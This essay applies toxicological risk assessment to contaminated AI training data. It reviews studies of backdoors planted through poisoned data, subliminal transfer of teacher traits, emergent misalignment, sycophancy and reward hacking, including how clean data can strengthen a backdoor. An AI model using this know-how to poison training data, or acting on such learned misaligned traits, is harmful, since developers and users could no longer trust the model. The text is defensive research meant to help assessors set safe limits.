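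The term *c*/*n*ₚ measures how far the penalty outweighs the poisoned examples. It shrinks as more poisoned examples are added, and clean data can't affect it. The term *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀) measures the confusion between task and trigger, and adding matching clean data shrinks it.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the two terms are 0.3 and 30, so *L* is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matching clean examples cuts the second term to 0.015 and raises *L* to about 0.76. Unlimited matching data would raise *L* only to 0.77, because the first term would still be 0.3. Adding unrelated data (*q* = 0) leaves *L* at 0.03. The similarity between 0.76 and the measured 72 percent means little, because the constants are only illustrative and *L* is not a rate of German answers.

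The formula also predicts a peak when the size of the training set is fixed. When *a* is small, the peak falls where the poisoned share is √*q* / (1 + √*q*), which is never more than half. A peak at 30 percent implies a *q* of about 0.18. That seems low for clean lists from the same kind of prompt, so the formula predicts the shape of the curve better than its details.

Measurements inside the models give some direct evidence for the explanation. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted a student's internal activity in the direction produced by the instruction to answer in German. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone had shifted slightly, by 100 units on prompts with Michael and 51 on prompts with other names, although it answered both in English. A student trained on a mixture had shifted by 600 units on prompts with Michael and hardly at all in that direction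 on the others. The small shift has been measured in only one student so far, but if it proves reliable, an assessor could use it as an early sign of a trait that the student's answers don't yet show.

Several results don't fit the formula. With no clean data, *L* stays below *a*/(*a* + *c*), about 0.03, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. Yet Gemma learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it answered Michael in German every time. The formula also predicts a stronger effect when both kinds of data increase. But in the experiment with the misaligned teacher, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists gave a misalignment rate of 70 percent, while 150,000 of each gave 26 percent. The formula also omits the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. When the researchers switched to a simpler optimiser, Gemma never learned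 the German backdoor.

### Where the effect stops

Clarke and colleagues have not tested homeopathic learning in pretraining or in large models. Their language models had about 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the experiments used LoRA. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, all nine runs learned the backdoor, but six later lost it completely.

To have an effect, the poisoned data also needed a feature that the clean data lacked. Removing the names from all examples brought the rate of German answers to zero in each of nine settings, including some where it had exceeded 90 percent with the names.

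Qwen also needed a minimum amount of poison to learn the backdoor. With 100,000 clean lists, 500 poisoned lists were enough but 400 were not. The minimum appears to depend on having about one poisoned example per training batch, and below that level further dilution weakens the backdoor. When 500 poisoned lists were mixed with 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates in two runs were 10 and 24 percent, compared with 0 and 2 percent when there were 200,000 clean ones. This minimum probably doesn't apply to all backdoors, because Souly and colleagues' models learned one from 250 poisoned documents even though most of their pretraining batches would have contained none. Those documents showed the unwanted behaviour openly, unlike the number lists.

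Unrelated clean data mostly didn't strengthen the poison's effect. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean lists, the German answers disappeared, and so did the 19th-century persona. Reward hacking was a partial exception. With 20 percent of the examples poisoned, the rate of misaligned answers was 6.7 percent for the poison alone, 6.0 percent with school mathematics problems, 9.7 percent with a common set of general instructions, and 15.7 percent with closely matching data. Most fine-tuning sets contain a variety of tasks, so some of their clean data may well match a suspect batch. Replacing only half of the clean number lists with general instructions lowered the rate of German answers from 33.6 percent to 28.4 or 10.4 percent, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions.

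### When clean data weakens a trait

Earlier studies found that clean data either made little difference or helped. In the best-known case of little difference, the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the amount of clean data grew. Clarke and colleagues also cite Rando and Tramèr (2023), whose backdoor failed when they poisoned less than about 5 percent of the human-preference training data. In a study of subliminal learning by Schrodi and colleagues (2025), drawing a quarter of the training data from an unbiased teacher almost eliminated the biased teacher's trait in the student.

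Much of the disagreement may come from whether the clean examples contain the trigger. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, fine-tuned models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on answers that combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as dangerous medical advice. Most of the training prompts explicitly asked for the unwanted trait. The researchers then replaced up to half of the bad answers with clean ones but kept the request in the prompt, so the clean examples contained the trigger too. On average across six pairs of traits, the unwanted trait under that prompt fell roughly in line with the share of bad answers that remained.

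That is ordinary dilution, as dose addition would predict. The clean answers contradicted the link between the trigger and the trait, whereas Clarke and colleagues' clean lists did not contradict it and ruled out the alternative. Ordinary subliminal learning has no trigger, so an unbiased teacher's data contradicts the trait directly, which fits Schrodi and colleagues' result.

When a model would have learned a trait anyway, clean data without the trigger can also confine that trait to prompts with the trigger. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, Qwen gave misaligned answers 19 to 25 percent of the time after training on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice. Adding 30,000 general examples reduced this to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent, close to the untrained model's 4.8 percent. But when 6,000 examples of the same advice carried a meaningless tag, the model gave misaligned answers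 to 39 to 44 percent of prompts with the tag, despite the same 30,000 clean examples, and to at most 3.6 percent of prompts without it. The comparison is imperfect because the tagged mixture had four times as much bad advice, but the tag evidently kept the clean examples from diluting the misalignment. This is conditional misalignment rather than homeopathic learning, because the advice was harmful on its own.

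### Consequences for a limit

A developer who tests a suspect batch alone could approve the German lists at a dose of 100 percent, then mix them with trusted data as an extra precaution and produce the backdoor. Capping the share of suspect data would not necessarily prevent this. In the sets of 30,000 lists, a cap of 30 percent would have allowed the most effective dose tested.

A curve that rises and then falls can also have two benchmark doses. If the benchmark response is one more bad answer per hundred, the curve reaches it once while rising and again while falling. Any dose below the lower benchmark dose or above the higher one would meet the standard. Only the lower one can serve as the basis for a limit, because later dilution could move a dose from above the higher one into the dangerous range between them.

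Toxicologists are wary of reports of such non-monotonic curves. *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses on EFSA's human health risk assessments* (More, Benford and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of 179 sets of results from live animals that seemed to show one. The reviewers applied six checks, including whether chance or a single odd dose group could explain the shape, and only ten sets passed them all. The usual problem was a single odd dose group. The German curve is better supported than most of those, because it covers many doses and the researchers reproduced its shape in separate runs.

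Testing too few doses can also miss a peak. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on sets of 5,000 bird names and varied the share that were obsolete. Qwen gave 19th-century answers 39 to 61 percent of the time when 2 to 15 percent of the names were obsolete, but at most 4.9 percent of the time when none were or when at least 60 percent were. An assessor who tested only doses of 0, 60 and 100 percent would have seen almost no effect and set the NOAEL at 100 percent.

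Approving batches one at a time can also miss harm that arises when they are combined. In their guidance on mixtures, More and colleagues report experiments in which combinations of 14 or 19 pollutants, each at the concentration that EU standards allow, harmed algae, water fleas, and fish and frog embryos. With training data, one approved batch could supply the contrast that activates another. Clarke and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a student on the outputs of several specialised models. If one of them has an unwanted trait, its specialty could become the trigger for that trait, and the other models' outputs would be the clean data.

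### What an assessor can do

The most reliable test uses the mixture the developer intends to train on. Toxicology assessors similarly test a poorly characterised mixture as if it were a single substance. Prompts that imitate the suspect batch are also important, because prompts without the trigger showed no effect in most of these experiments. If the developer later changes the trusted data, the old result may no longer apply.

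For a large fine-tuning set, testing a smaller version of the mixture would take less compute, but shrinking everything in proportion could leave too few suspect examples to have an effect. It is probably better to keep all of them and cut only the trusted data. With the illustrative constants and perfectly matching data, 5,000 suspect and 10,000 trusted examples give an *L* of 0.69, about nine-tenths of the value with 100,000 trusted examples. Shrinking both parts of the full mixture tenfold, to 500 and 10,000, gives only 0.24. The trusted part still can't be too small. In the bird experiment, adding 1,000 clean names to 600 obsolete ones had no visible effect, and the rate began to rise only at 3,000. A pretraining corpus is too big for this approach, so the assessor would have to use a smaller mixture and treat a clean result with more suspicion.

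Testing a range of shares guards against missing the peak in harm. Doses of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 percent would have caught it in both the German and the bird experiments. If harm rises and then falls, the assessor should fit the curve only to the doses up to the peak. EFSA allows assessors to leave out a high dose when a different effect interferes, which is a reasonable precedent if repeated runs confirm the fall.

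Developers can also try to remove whatever distinguishes the batch from the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues suggest deleting or standardising templates and tags that identify which model wrote the batch. They haven't tested this as a defence, but their results without names are encouraging.

Some marks cannot be deleted. If a batch is all legal advice, its topic sets it apart, and the developer presumably wants the student to learn about law. Trusted legal advice from another source could then counter the link between the topic and the trait, much as the clean answers did in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' experiments, but it would take a lot. In those experiments, replacing half of the bad answers left roughly half of the unwanted trait.

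## Judging doses too small to test

A dosing study can measure harm only where it is fairly common. The amount of contaminant a developer hopes to tolerate may be a hundredth or a thousandth of the lowest dose in the study, and an experiment of any practical size would probably detect no harm at that dose. The assessor therefore has to assume a shape for the dose-response curve between zero and the lowest tested dose, and that assumption can affect the limit more than the data do.

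### How assessors go below the data

Dividing a reference point by uncertainty factors assumes a threshold, which is reasonable for most chemicals because the body can clear or repair a little damage. Assessors usually don't assume a threshold for carcinogens that damage DNA, because a single mutation could in principle start a tumour.

EPA defaults to a straight line down to zero dose because the line generally errs on the side of protecting health. Its 2005 cancer guidelines also call for it when a chemical damages DNA directly, or when people's exposure is already close to the doses that trigger cancer.

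European assessors used to advise keeping exposure to DNA-damaging carcinogens "as low as reasonably achievable". EFSA's *Explanatory Note of the Opinion on a Harmonised Approach* (2005) objects that this advice gives no way to compare substances and doesn't account for how potent each one is. EFSA chose the margin of exposure instead. It judged that a margin of 10,000 or more would be of low concern if the reference point was the BMDL for a 10 percent rise in tumours in animals.

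Bennekou, Allende and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statement on the use and interpretation of the margin of exposure approach* that the 10,000 is 100 times 100. The first 100 is the usual allowance for differences between animals and people, and among people. The second covers uncertainties specific to these carcinogens, and EFSA's *Margin of Exposure* splits it into 10 for differences in how well people's cells repair DNA and 10 for other uncertainties. A major one is how quickly the risk falls at doses below the reference point, which is itself a dose that may cause tumours. For other substances, EFSA usually wants a margin of at least 100, or 200 to 500 if the data have gaps.

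A straight line from zero to the benchmark dose gives a rough estimate of the extra risk at such a margin. The estimate is the benchmark response divided by the margin, so a 10 percent response and a margin of 10,000 give an extra risk of one in 100,000. EFSA does not make this conversion, and Bennekou and colleagues warn that a margin does not translate directly into a risk.

Their statement also clarifies some terms. Some agencies used "margin of safety" to mean the margin of exposure, while others used it for the gap between a safe intake and the actual one. EFSA now uses only "margin of exposure". In its assessments of human health, "concern" means that risk managers need to act. EFSA uses "low concern" for DNA-damaging carcinogens with a large enough margin, meaning that action is a lower priority. For other substances, it may conclude that there is no safety concern.

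### The dispute over thresholds

Toxicologists disagree about how widely to assume thresholds. White, Cote and colleagues (2008), in *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report*, describe a meeting of 17 experts. For both cancer and other harms, most of them preferred to assume that risk rises in a straight line with dose, with no threshold, unless detailed knowledge of the mechanism supported a different model. They argued that people differ in sensitivity, so individual thresholds are spread across a range of doses and the population as a whole has no clear threshold. Many people are also already developing a disease from other causes, and a small added exposure is enough to make some of them ill. Large studies of people exposed to lead, ozone and second-hand smoke had generally found no threshold.

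Rhomberg, Goodman and colleagues replied in *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (2011) that differences in sensitivity stretch the curve out but do not make it straight. The argument about existing disease works only if the chemical acts through the same process as the disease, which they think is unusual outside cancer. Errors in measuring people's exposure can also make a curve with a threshold look straight. One of them worked for Dow Chemical, which had an interest in the outcome, but their point about a shared process is good and also applies to language models.

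For a model, the population is the range of prompts that people might send. Suppose each prompt pushes the model towards a bad answer with some strength, the strengths follow a bell curve, and the model answers badly whenever the push exceeds a fixed level. Contamination makes every push stronger by the same amount. If a clean model answers badly 1 percent of the time, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation raises the rate to 1.3 percent, and a shift of a full standard deviation raises it to about 9 percent. If a clean model answers badly once in a million times, a shift of a full standard deviation raises the rate only to about one in 11,000. Neither dose-response curve has a threshold, but a test of 3,000 answers would probably find no harm in the second case.

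EPA's newer guidelines for harms other than cancer no longer assume that a threshold exists, because a true threshold is hard to distinguish experimentally from a curve that is very flat at low doses.

The example also suggests that training harms are least likely to have a threshold when clean models already produce them. Friedrich and colleagues' image generator made unsafe images for 16.6 percent of test prompts at zero dose, so some of the other prompts were presumably close to producing them too. The Hill curve they fitted is not further evidence, because no Hill curve has a threshold. A clean model has practically no tendency to produce gibberish after an arbitrary trigger, so this argument is much weaker for backdoors.

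### A reported jump at 250 examples

In *Subliminal Corruption*, Vir and Bhatnagar (2025) make the most direct claim of a threshold for a trait in model-written data. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to be sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users' false statements, which it did more than 90 percent of the time. This copy, the teacher, then wrote lists of random numbers. The students were copies of a GPT-2 that had learned to correct users, and each trained on 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 of the teacher's lists.

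At 250 lists, the rate of sycophantic answers reached about 94 percent, a rise of more than 50 points. At higher doses it stayed within about 10 points of that level. Vir and Bhatnagar conclude that alignment fails in a "sharp phase transition" at a critical amount of poisoned data.

The results don't establish that. No student trained on between 100 and 250 lists, so a smooth climb over that range would have produced the same results. The "breaking point" isn't evidence of a threshold either, because it is defined as the smallest tested number of lists at which sycophancy exceeds the original GPT-2's rate by 5 percent. Any curve that rises far enough passes such a point, even a straight line from zero. Toxicologists would call the 5 percent increase a benchmark response.

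The scoring could also have produced a jump. The judge was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that measures how similar two texts are. If an answer counts as sycophantic when its similarity to a sycophantic example exceeds 0.50, and most answers score 0.48, then training that raises every score by 0.04 would flip those answers all at once. Similarity is also a poor measure of whether an answer agrees with the user, since "you are right about that" and "you are not right about that" share most of their words.

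Other measures have the same problem. If a test marks a ten-word answer correct only when every word matches, a model that gets each word right 80 percent of the time passes 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per word it passes 60 percent of the time, so a modest improvement on each word looks like a sudden new ability.

Vir and Bhatnagar trained control students on lists from the original GPT-2, and these stayed close to the original on their own measures of alignment. But on public benchmarks most of the controls declined too, and every model lost about a quarter of its reasoning score. Training on number lists evidently damages a model this small, whichever model wrote them. Vir and Bhatnagar report no repeat runs, and 250 examples is very few, since most demonstrations of subliminal learning have needed tens of thousands. An assessor shouldn't base a limit on this jump until someone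 reproduces it with more doses, several seeds and a better judge.

The evidence for a threshold is stronger for backdoors, which failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 across a wide range of model sizes. The "toxic persona" feature responded at doses too low to produce misaligned answers, which is evidence against a threshold for emergent misalignment.

### An error that more data does not remove

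Theory gives a reason to doubt thresholds for at least one harm, the loss of accuracy from training on another model's labels. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, study a simple model that adjusts its weights after each example, as neural networks do. A teacher whose rule differs from the true one labels a share *p* of the examples. Each real example moves the weights towards the true rule and each synthetic example towards the teacher's, so the weights settle at the average of the two.

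If the true rule is *y* = 2*x*, the teacher's rule is *y* = 3*x*, and 10 percent of the examples are synthetic, the model learns *y* = 2.1*x*. Li and Zou call this shift "drift". It equals the synthetic share, *p*, times the difference between the rules, so the squared error it causes is proportional to *p*². More data reduces the other sources of error but not the drift, because a larger training set with the same mixture has the same average. Li and Zou prove that the error can't fall below the amount caused by drift while *p* stays fixed.

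Their analysis builds on Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who found the same floor without following the training step by step. For ordinary linear regression, their formula is

test error = σ²φ/(1 − φ) + [*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)φ/(1 − φ)] × *c*².

Here φ is the number of weights divided by the number of examples, σ² is the noise in the labels, and *c*² measures how far the teacher's rule is from the true one. If σ² and *c*² are both 1 and the model has 1,000 weights, the error is about 0.001 with a million real examples and no synthetic ones, and 0.00001 with 100 million. If 10 percent of the examples are synthetic, the error is 0.011 with a million examples and still 0.010 with 100 million.

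Dohmatob and colleagues write that a synthetic share of one in 1,000 can be enough for model collapse, by which they mean that more data stops helping. With *c*² at 1, that share leaves an error floor of one millionth, which most developers would never notice.

The formula has no threshold, since any share above zero leaves some error. Cutting the share from 10 percent to 1 percent lowers the floor a hundredfold, while a straight line would predict a tenfold drop and so be too cautious by a factor of ten. This faster drop doesn't continue at very small shares, because once *p* is smaller than φ, the second term in the brackets is larger than *p*² and nearly proportional to *p*. The shape of the curve also depends on the endpoint. Drift is proportional to *p*, so a measure of how far a model's views lean in one direction could fall in a straight line while its squared error falls much faster.

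The evidence from language models is mixed. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on children's stories, varying the share written by another GPT-2 from 0.1 to 100 percent. Moderate synthetic shares slowed the improvement from extra data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but did not observe this in the mixtures. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of pretraining on a mixture of natural text and rephrased synthetic text did no harm at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style synthetic text often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural. The two results are compatible if rephrased text stays close to the original and so has a small *c*².

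The order of training also matters. In Li and Zou's analysis, the floor disappears if the model trains on all the synthetic data before the real data, because the later examples move the weights back to the true rule. They saw the same pattern in a small image classifier and a language model. A developer who finishes training on trusted data might therefore tolerate a larger synthetic share, at least for average accuracy. Rare harms may be harder to remove. GPT-4o was still misaligned on some coding-style prompts after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

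### What a clean test can rule out

Testing can't settle the question by finding no harm, because a clean result always leaves room for a small rate. If the true rate of bad answers is *r*, the chance that *n* independent answers are all good is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The intervals quoted earlier for small studies are slightly wider because they leave 2.5 percent at each end.)

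After 3,000 clean answers, the rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000. The table's last column applies each bound to a deployed model that gives 100 million answers a day, an assumed figure that is modest for a popular chatbot.

| Clean answers in the test | Highest plausible rate | Bad answers per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
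| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be zero. Test prompts also tend to be more provocative than ordinary ones, so the rate in use is often lower. But the rule covers only prompts like those in the test, so even thirty million clean answers give no assurance about a trigger that none of the prompts contained.

The rule applies to training runs as well as answers. Souly and colleagues' design included 24 runs with 100 poisoned documents each. If the backdoor failed in every run, and the runs were comparable, it could still have about a 12 percent chance of working in another such run.

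For some harms, an assessor can get below the bound without millions of answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so the assessor can work out the chance of a particular bad answer even if the model never gives it. Comparing that probability at several low doses would also avoid the artificial jumps that come from scoring answers as either good or bad. The method works well for a backdoor with a fixed output but less well for harmful advice, which a model can word in countless ways.

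### Which assumption to use

An assessor can reasonably assume a threshold when a plausible mechanism explains why small doses do nothing and the data agree with it. The data should include several doses below the supposed threshold, with enough runs at each to make a lucky result unlikely. A sensitive measure, such as the probability of the bad answer or the activity of a related feature, should stay flat across those doses. The threshold should also hold when the learning rate and the trusted data change, since both can affect how much contaminant causes harm.

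Without such evidence, the margin of exposure is safer, because it doesn't present any dose as harmless. A developer shouldn't copy EFSA's figure of 10,000, because it includes an allowance for the difference between animals and people and starts from a 10 percent response. The developer could instead set the minimum margin by dividing the benchmark response by the highest rate of harm it would accept. With a benchmark response of 1 percent and an acceptable rate of one in 100,000, the margin would have to be at least 1,000, before any allowance for other uncertainties.

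That calculation assumes the curve below the reference point is straight or gets steeper as the dose rises. If harm rises quickly at first and then levels off, as misalignment did under the coding prompt, a line drawn from a dose on the flat part would understate the risk at low doses. The reference point has to come from the part of the curve where harm is still rising steeply.

On present evidence, the main hazards divide like this:

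| Hazard | Safer assumption | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| A known backdoor that poisoned documents show openly | Threshold, for that contaminant only | A rising probability of the behaviour at counts below 100 |
| Emergent misalignment | No threshold | No change in answers or internal features at several low doses |
| Traits inherited from a teacher | No threshold | A jump that persists with closely spaced doses, repeat runs and a better judge |
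| Unsafe content that clean models already produce | No threshold | Signs that contamination acts separately from whatever causes the existing rate |
| Lower accuracy from a teacher's wrong labels | No threshold | Proof that later training on real data removes the error in large models |

The threshold for a known backdoor gives little protection against an attacker, who can look for a contaminant that works at a lower count. A large margin also doesn't justify adding bad data. EFSA holds that carcinogens that damage DNA should not, in principle, be deliberately added to food, and it uses the margin to judge those that are present anyway. A developer could likewise use a margin to judge traces of unknown model-written text in a web corpus, but not to justify training on the output of a teacher model it knows is misaligned.

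## Dividing by uncertainty factors

When the evidence supports a threshold, an assessor divides the reference point by uncertainty factors to get a limit. For chemicals, the usual total divisor is 100, which toxicologists settled on before they had much data to justify it. Training data has no usual divisor, though experiments suggest rough sizes for a few of the factors it would need. Division cannot correct for some differences between a test model and a production model.

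### Where the factor of 100 came from

In 1954, Lehman and Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the highest dose that had no effect in animals by 100. Martin, Scholze and Kortenkamp call the number arbitrary in *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013), as did the international committee on food additives that endorsed it in 1957. The committee wanted it to cover differences between species, the small number of animals in a study, the wider range of illnesses among people, errors in estimating what people eat, and additives that strengthen one another's effects.

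By the early 1980s, regulators treated the factor of 100 as two factors of 10, one for differences between species and one for differences among people, and no longer counted combined effects. In 1993 the toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each 10 into 4 for how the body absorbs and clears a chemical and 2.5 for how strongly its tissues react. His data on how clearance varies among people covered only seven compounds, six of them drugs. He chose values that multiply to 100 so that his scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants". The split is still useful because an assessor with good data on one part can replace the default for that part and keep the others.

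*New approach methodologies (NAMs) for the in vitro assessment of cleaning products*, a workshop report, lists three further factors that EPA uses. One applies when every tested dose did harm, so the study has no NOAEL. Another covers studies that were too short, and the third covers missing studies that might have revealed a more sensitive endpoint. Each is usually 10 or less. When EPA set a long-term limit for the insecticide chlorpyrifos, even the lowest tested dose, 0.3 mg per kilogram per day, had blocked an enzyme that nerves need. EPA divided that dose by the usual 100 and by another 10 for the missing NOAEL, which gave a limit of 0.0003 mg per kilogram per day.

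EPA's 2002 review of its methods recommended a combined factor of no more than 3,000. It also recommended against setting a limit when four or more gaps each need the full factor of 10. Beyond these bounds, the data are too weak to support a limit.

### Factors for trained models

Going from a small test model to a large production model is like going from rats to people. For backdoors, the right uncertainty factor may be close to 1, since 250 poisoned documents worked in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For leaked test questions the factor is larger, because four copies raised the score of a 1.6-billion-parameter model four times as much as they raised the score of a 124-million-parameter model.

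A small test model can also miss a harm. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained student models to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher model that preferred bears. The 160-million-parameter Pythia model passed the preference to every larger Pythia student up to 2.8 billion parameters, but as a student it picked up little from any larger teacher. A developer who tested a large teacher on that small student could have cleared the teacher even though it would affect a larger student.

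When the effect of body size is predictable, toxicologists adjust for it before applying any uncertainty factor. In *Probabilistic Points of Departure and Reference Doses*, Aurisano, Jolliet and colleagues (2023) divide a mouse's dose per kilogram by 7.3, the fourth root of the ratio between a person's weight and a mouse's. A dose of 10 mg per kilogram in mice becomes 1.4 mg per kilogram in people. A similar rule seems possible for memorised text, because researchers have already varied model size and dose together, but nobody has the data for such a rule on misalignment.

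The second factor of 10 covers differences among people, and its counterparts here are differences among training runs, prompts and model families. Differences among training runs need no factor if the study repeats each dose enough times, because the lower bound on the benchmark dose already allows for them. Differences among prompts are too large for a factor of 10. In one experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a Qwen student was trained on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 21 percent of its answers about animals when the system prompt called it Qwen in both training and testing, and in 98 percent when the prompt called it ChatGPT in both. When it was trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested with the Qwen one, the figure was 1 percent. No single multiplier would have predicted those results, so an assessor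 has to test a range of prompts. The effect also varied by model family, appearing in the paper's experiments with Qwen and Gemma but not with Llama 3.1.

No published experiment appears to measure the same contaminant in both fine-tuning and pretraining. The nearest evidence is from Souly and colleagues, who needed 50 to 90 examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo in fine-tuning and 100 to 250 documents to backdoor models in pretraining. Those counts are within a factor of five, but as shares of the training set they differ by a factor of more than 30,000 between the smallest fine-tuning set and the largest pretraining corpus. The backdoors also differed, so a small uncertainty factor is plausible if the dose is a count, but no factor makes sense if it is a share.

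Extrapolating from one round of training to several is like extrapolating from a short animal study to a lifetime of exposure. For chemicals, Aurisano and colleagues use a factor of 2 for studies of medium length and 5 for short ones. For models, the only estimates of this factor come from theory. In the line-fitting example of model collapse, the squared error never exceeds 1.64 times the first round's if each new batch of data is added to the old ones. A developer who keeps the old data could therefore justify a factor below 2 for this harm, assuming it is roughly proportional to dose. Nobody has measured how a trait such as misalignment builds up over many rounds.

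The best guide to the factor for missing endpoints is what happened when researchers added an endpoint. Measuring the "toxic persona" feature lowered the smallest dose that showed an effect fivefold for wrong health advice and fifteenfold for insecure code. Adding a coding-style prompt lowered the estimated reference point for insecure code about a hundredfold. A factor of 10 would have covered only the fivefold drop.

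A missing NOAEL is easier to fix. Repeating a two-year rat study at a lower dose is expensive, but another fine-tuning run often takes only hours, so the assessor should usually test the lower dose instead of dividing by 10. The same goes for several of the other gaps. Applying a factor of 10 for each of five gaps multiplies to 100,000, more than thirty times EPA's ceiling. Under EPA's rule, an assessor who exceeds the ceiling should collect better data before setting a limit.

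### Where multiplication fails

An uncertainty factor assumes that the untested model responds to the contaminant in the same way as the tested one, only at a lower dose. In people, that assumption fails for fava beans, which are harmless to most but can destroy the red blood cells of those with an inherited enzyme deficiency. A study of people without the deficiency would find no harmful dose, and dividing the largest portion they ate by 10 would not establish a safe portion for people with it. For chemicals that an enzyme clears poorly in some people, the remedy Martin and colleagues describe is to derive the factor from the sensitive group itself.

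Subliminal learning has a similar split. Cloud and colleagues paired teachers and students from five models: GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and Qwen2.5-7B. Students picked up the teacher's favourite animal from its number lists when both were copies of the same model, but hardly ever when they were different models. The preference did pass between GPT-4o and the full-size GPT-4.1, which reportedly started training from the same initial weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a small training step on a teacher's output moves a student with the same initial weights towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

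Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a consistent direction, and a student trained on the teacher's lists develops nearly the same shift. When they cancelled the shift while the teacher was writing its lists, almost none of the preference reached the student. In a model with different weights, the same concept corresponds to a different direction, so the lists carry no signal that model can use. Susceptibility also varied by trait. Preferences for four animals, including raccoons and frogs, never transferred, and adding those animals' directions to the untrained model's activity didn't produce the preferences either.

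More recent results mostly agree, with one important exception. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student from the same base model improved its own letter counting by 17 percentage points. A student from a different one scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for a control. But when Tang and colleagues trained many small Pythia students on number lists, some students with different initial weights did pick up the teacher's animal:

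| What teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Order of pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |

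The rises are in the probability that a student names its teacher's animal. Many of the strongest results between different models came after long training that also damaged the students' general ability, so ordinary fine-tuning would probably transfer less. Transfer evidently doesn't require shared weights, but they make a very large difference.

Suppose an assessor tests a teacher's lists on a student from another family and finds no harm even when the teacher wrote all the data. The NOAEL is then 100 percent, and dividing it by 100 gives a limit of 1 percent. The study gives no evidence that this limit is safe for a student that shares the teacher's weights, because it did not include a susceptible model. The assessor should test the model that the developer will train or, if that is too expensive, an earlier copy of it.

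Even tests on an earlier copy of the same model can mislead. Tang and colleagues compared copies of Pythia from different points in its pretraining and found that early copies passed on and picked up preferences much more weakly than late ones. Within one model's history, the strength of transfer was close to the product of a teacher's score and a student's score, corrected for how near the two copies were in training. This explained 95 to 98 percent of the variation. An assessor could in principle use such scores to scale up the response of an early copy, but the scores apply to the size of the effect, not to the dose.

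Division can even make a limit more dangerous if harm peaks at a middle dose. In the bird-name experiment by Clarke and colleagues, dividing the nearly harmless dose of 100 percent by 10 gives 10 percent, which is in the range where the effect was strongest.

### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

If subliminal learning happened only with LoRA, a developer who fine-tunes all of a model's weights could ignore it. LoRA's rank controls how many weights it adds. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* compared different ranks on sets of 10,000 number lists. As the rank increased, the trait grew stronger and then weaker, and it disappeared when training changed all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

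Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, replied that those comparisons used one learning rate for every rank and too little data. Feng chose the best learning rate for each rank and used up to a million lists. Low ranks learned the trait from about 10,000 lists, and every rank learned it from 250,000. Full fine-tuning caught up only as the number of lists approached a million. Repeating lists was a poor substitute for adding new ones, since 40 passes through 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800.

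Tang and colleagues also produced subliminal learning with full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter model. The evidence now favours Feng's position. LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce, but the effect can occur without it.

The dispute also produced one of the few measured factors, since full fine-tuning needed up to 100 times as many lists as low-rank LoRA. An assessor who tests with full fine-tuning for a developer who uses LoRA might reasonably divide by 100. If the assessor uses LoRA and the developer uses full fine-tuning, the test is already cautious. But this holds only for number lists. When Feng trained a student on pairs of better and worse answers selected to favour owls, higher ranks learned the preference more strongly, so the factor would have adjusted the limit in the wrong direction.

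### One document in 260 billion tokens

Dividing an already tiny reference point by uncertainty factors can amount to a ban. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, 100 poisoned documents had no observed effect. Dividing by the customary 100 leaves a limit of one document, which at average length makes up about one in every 155 million of the 260 billion tokens used to train their largest model. Any further factor would lower the limit below one document.

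The evidence gives little support for a factor as large as 100. Model size made no clear difference. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning runs, 80 percent success usually took 50 to 90 examples, at least half the NOAEL, although 20 were enough at a high learning rate. A factor of 10 would set the limit at ten documents, which is below all of those counts, but a developer who takes in any untrusted web text could exceed it without noticing. An attacker's next backdoor might also work with fewer than ten.

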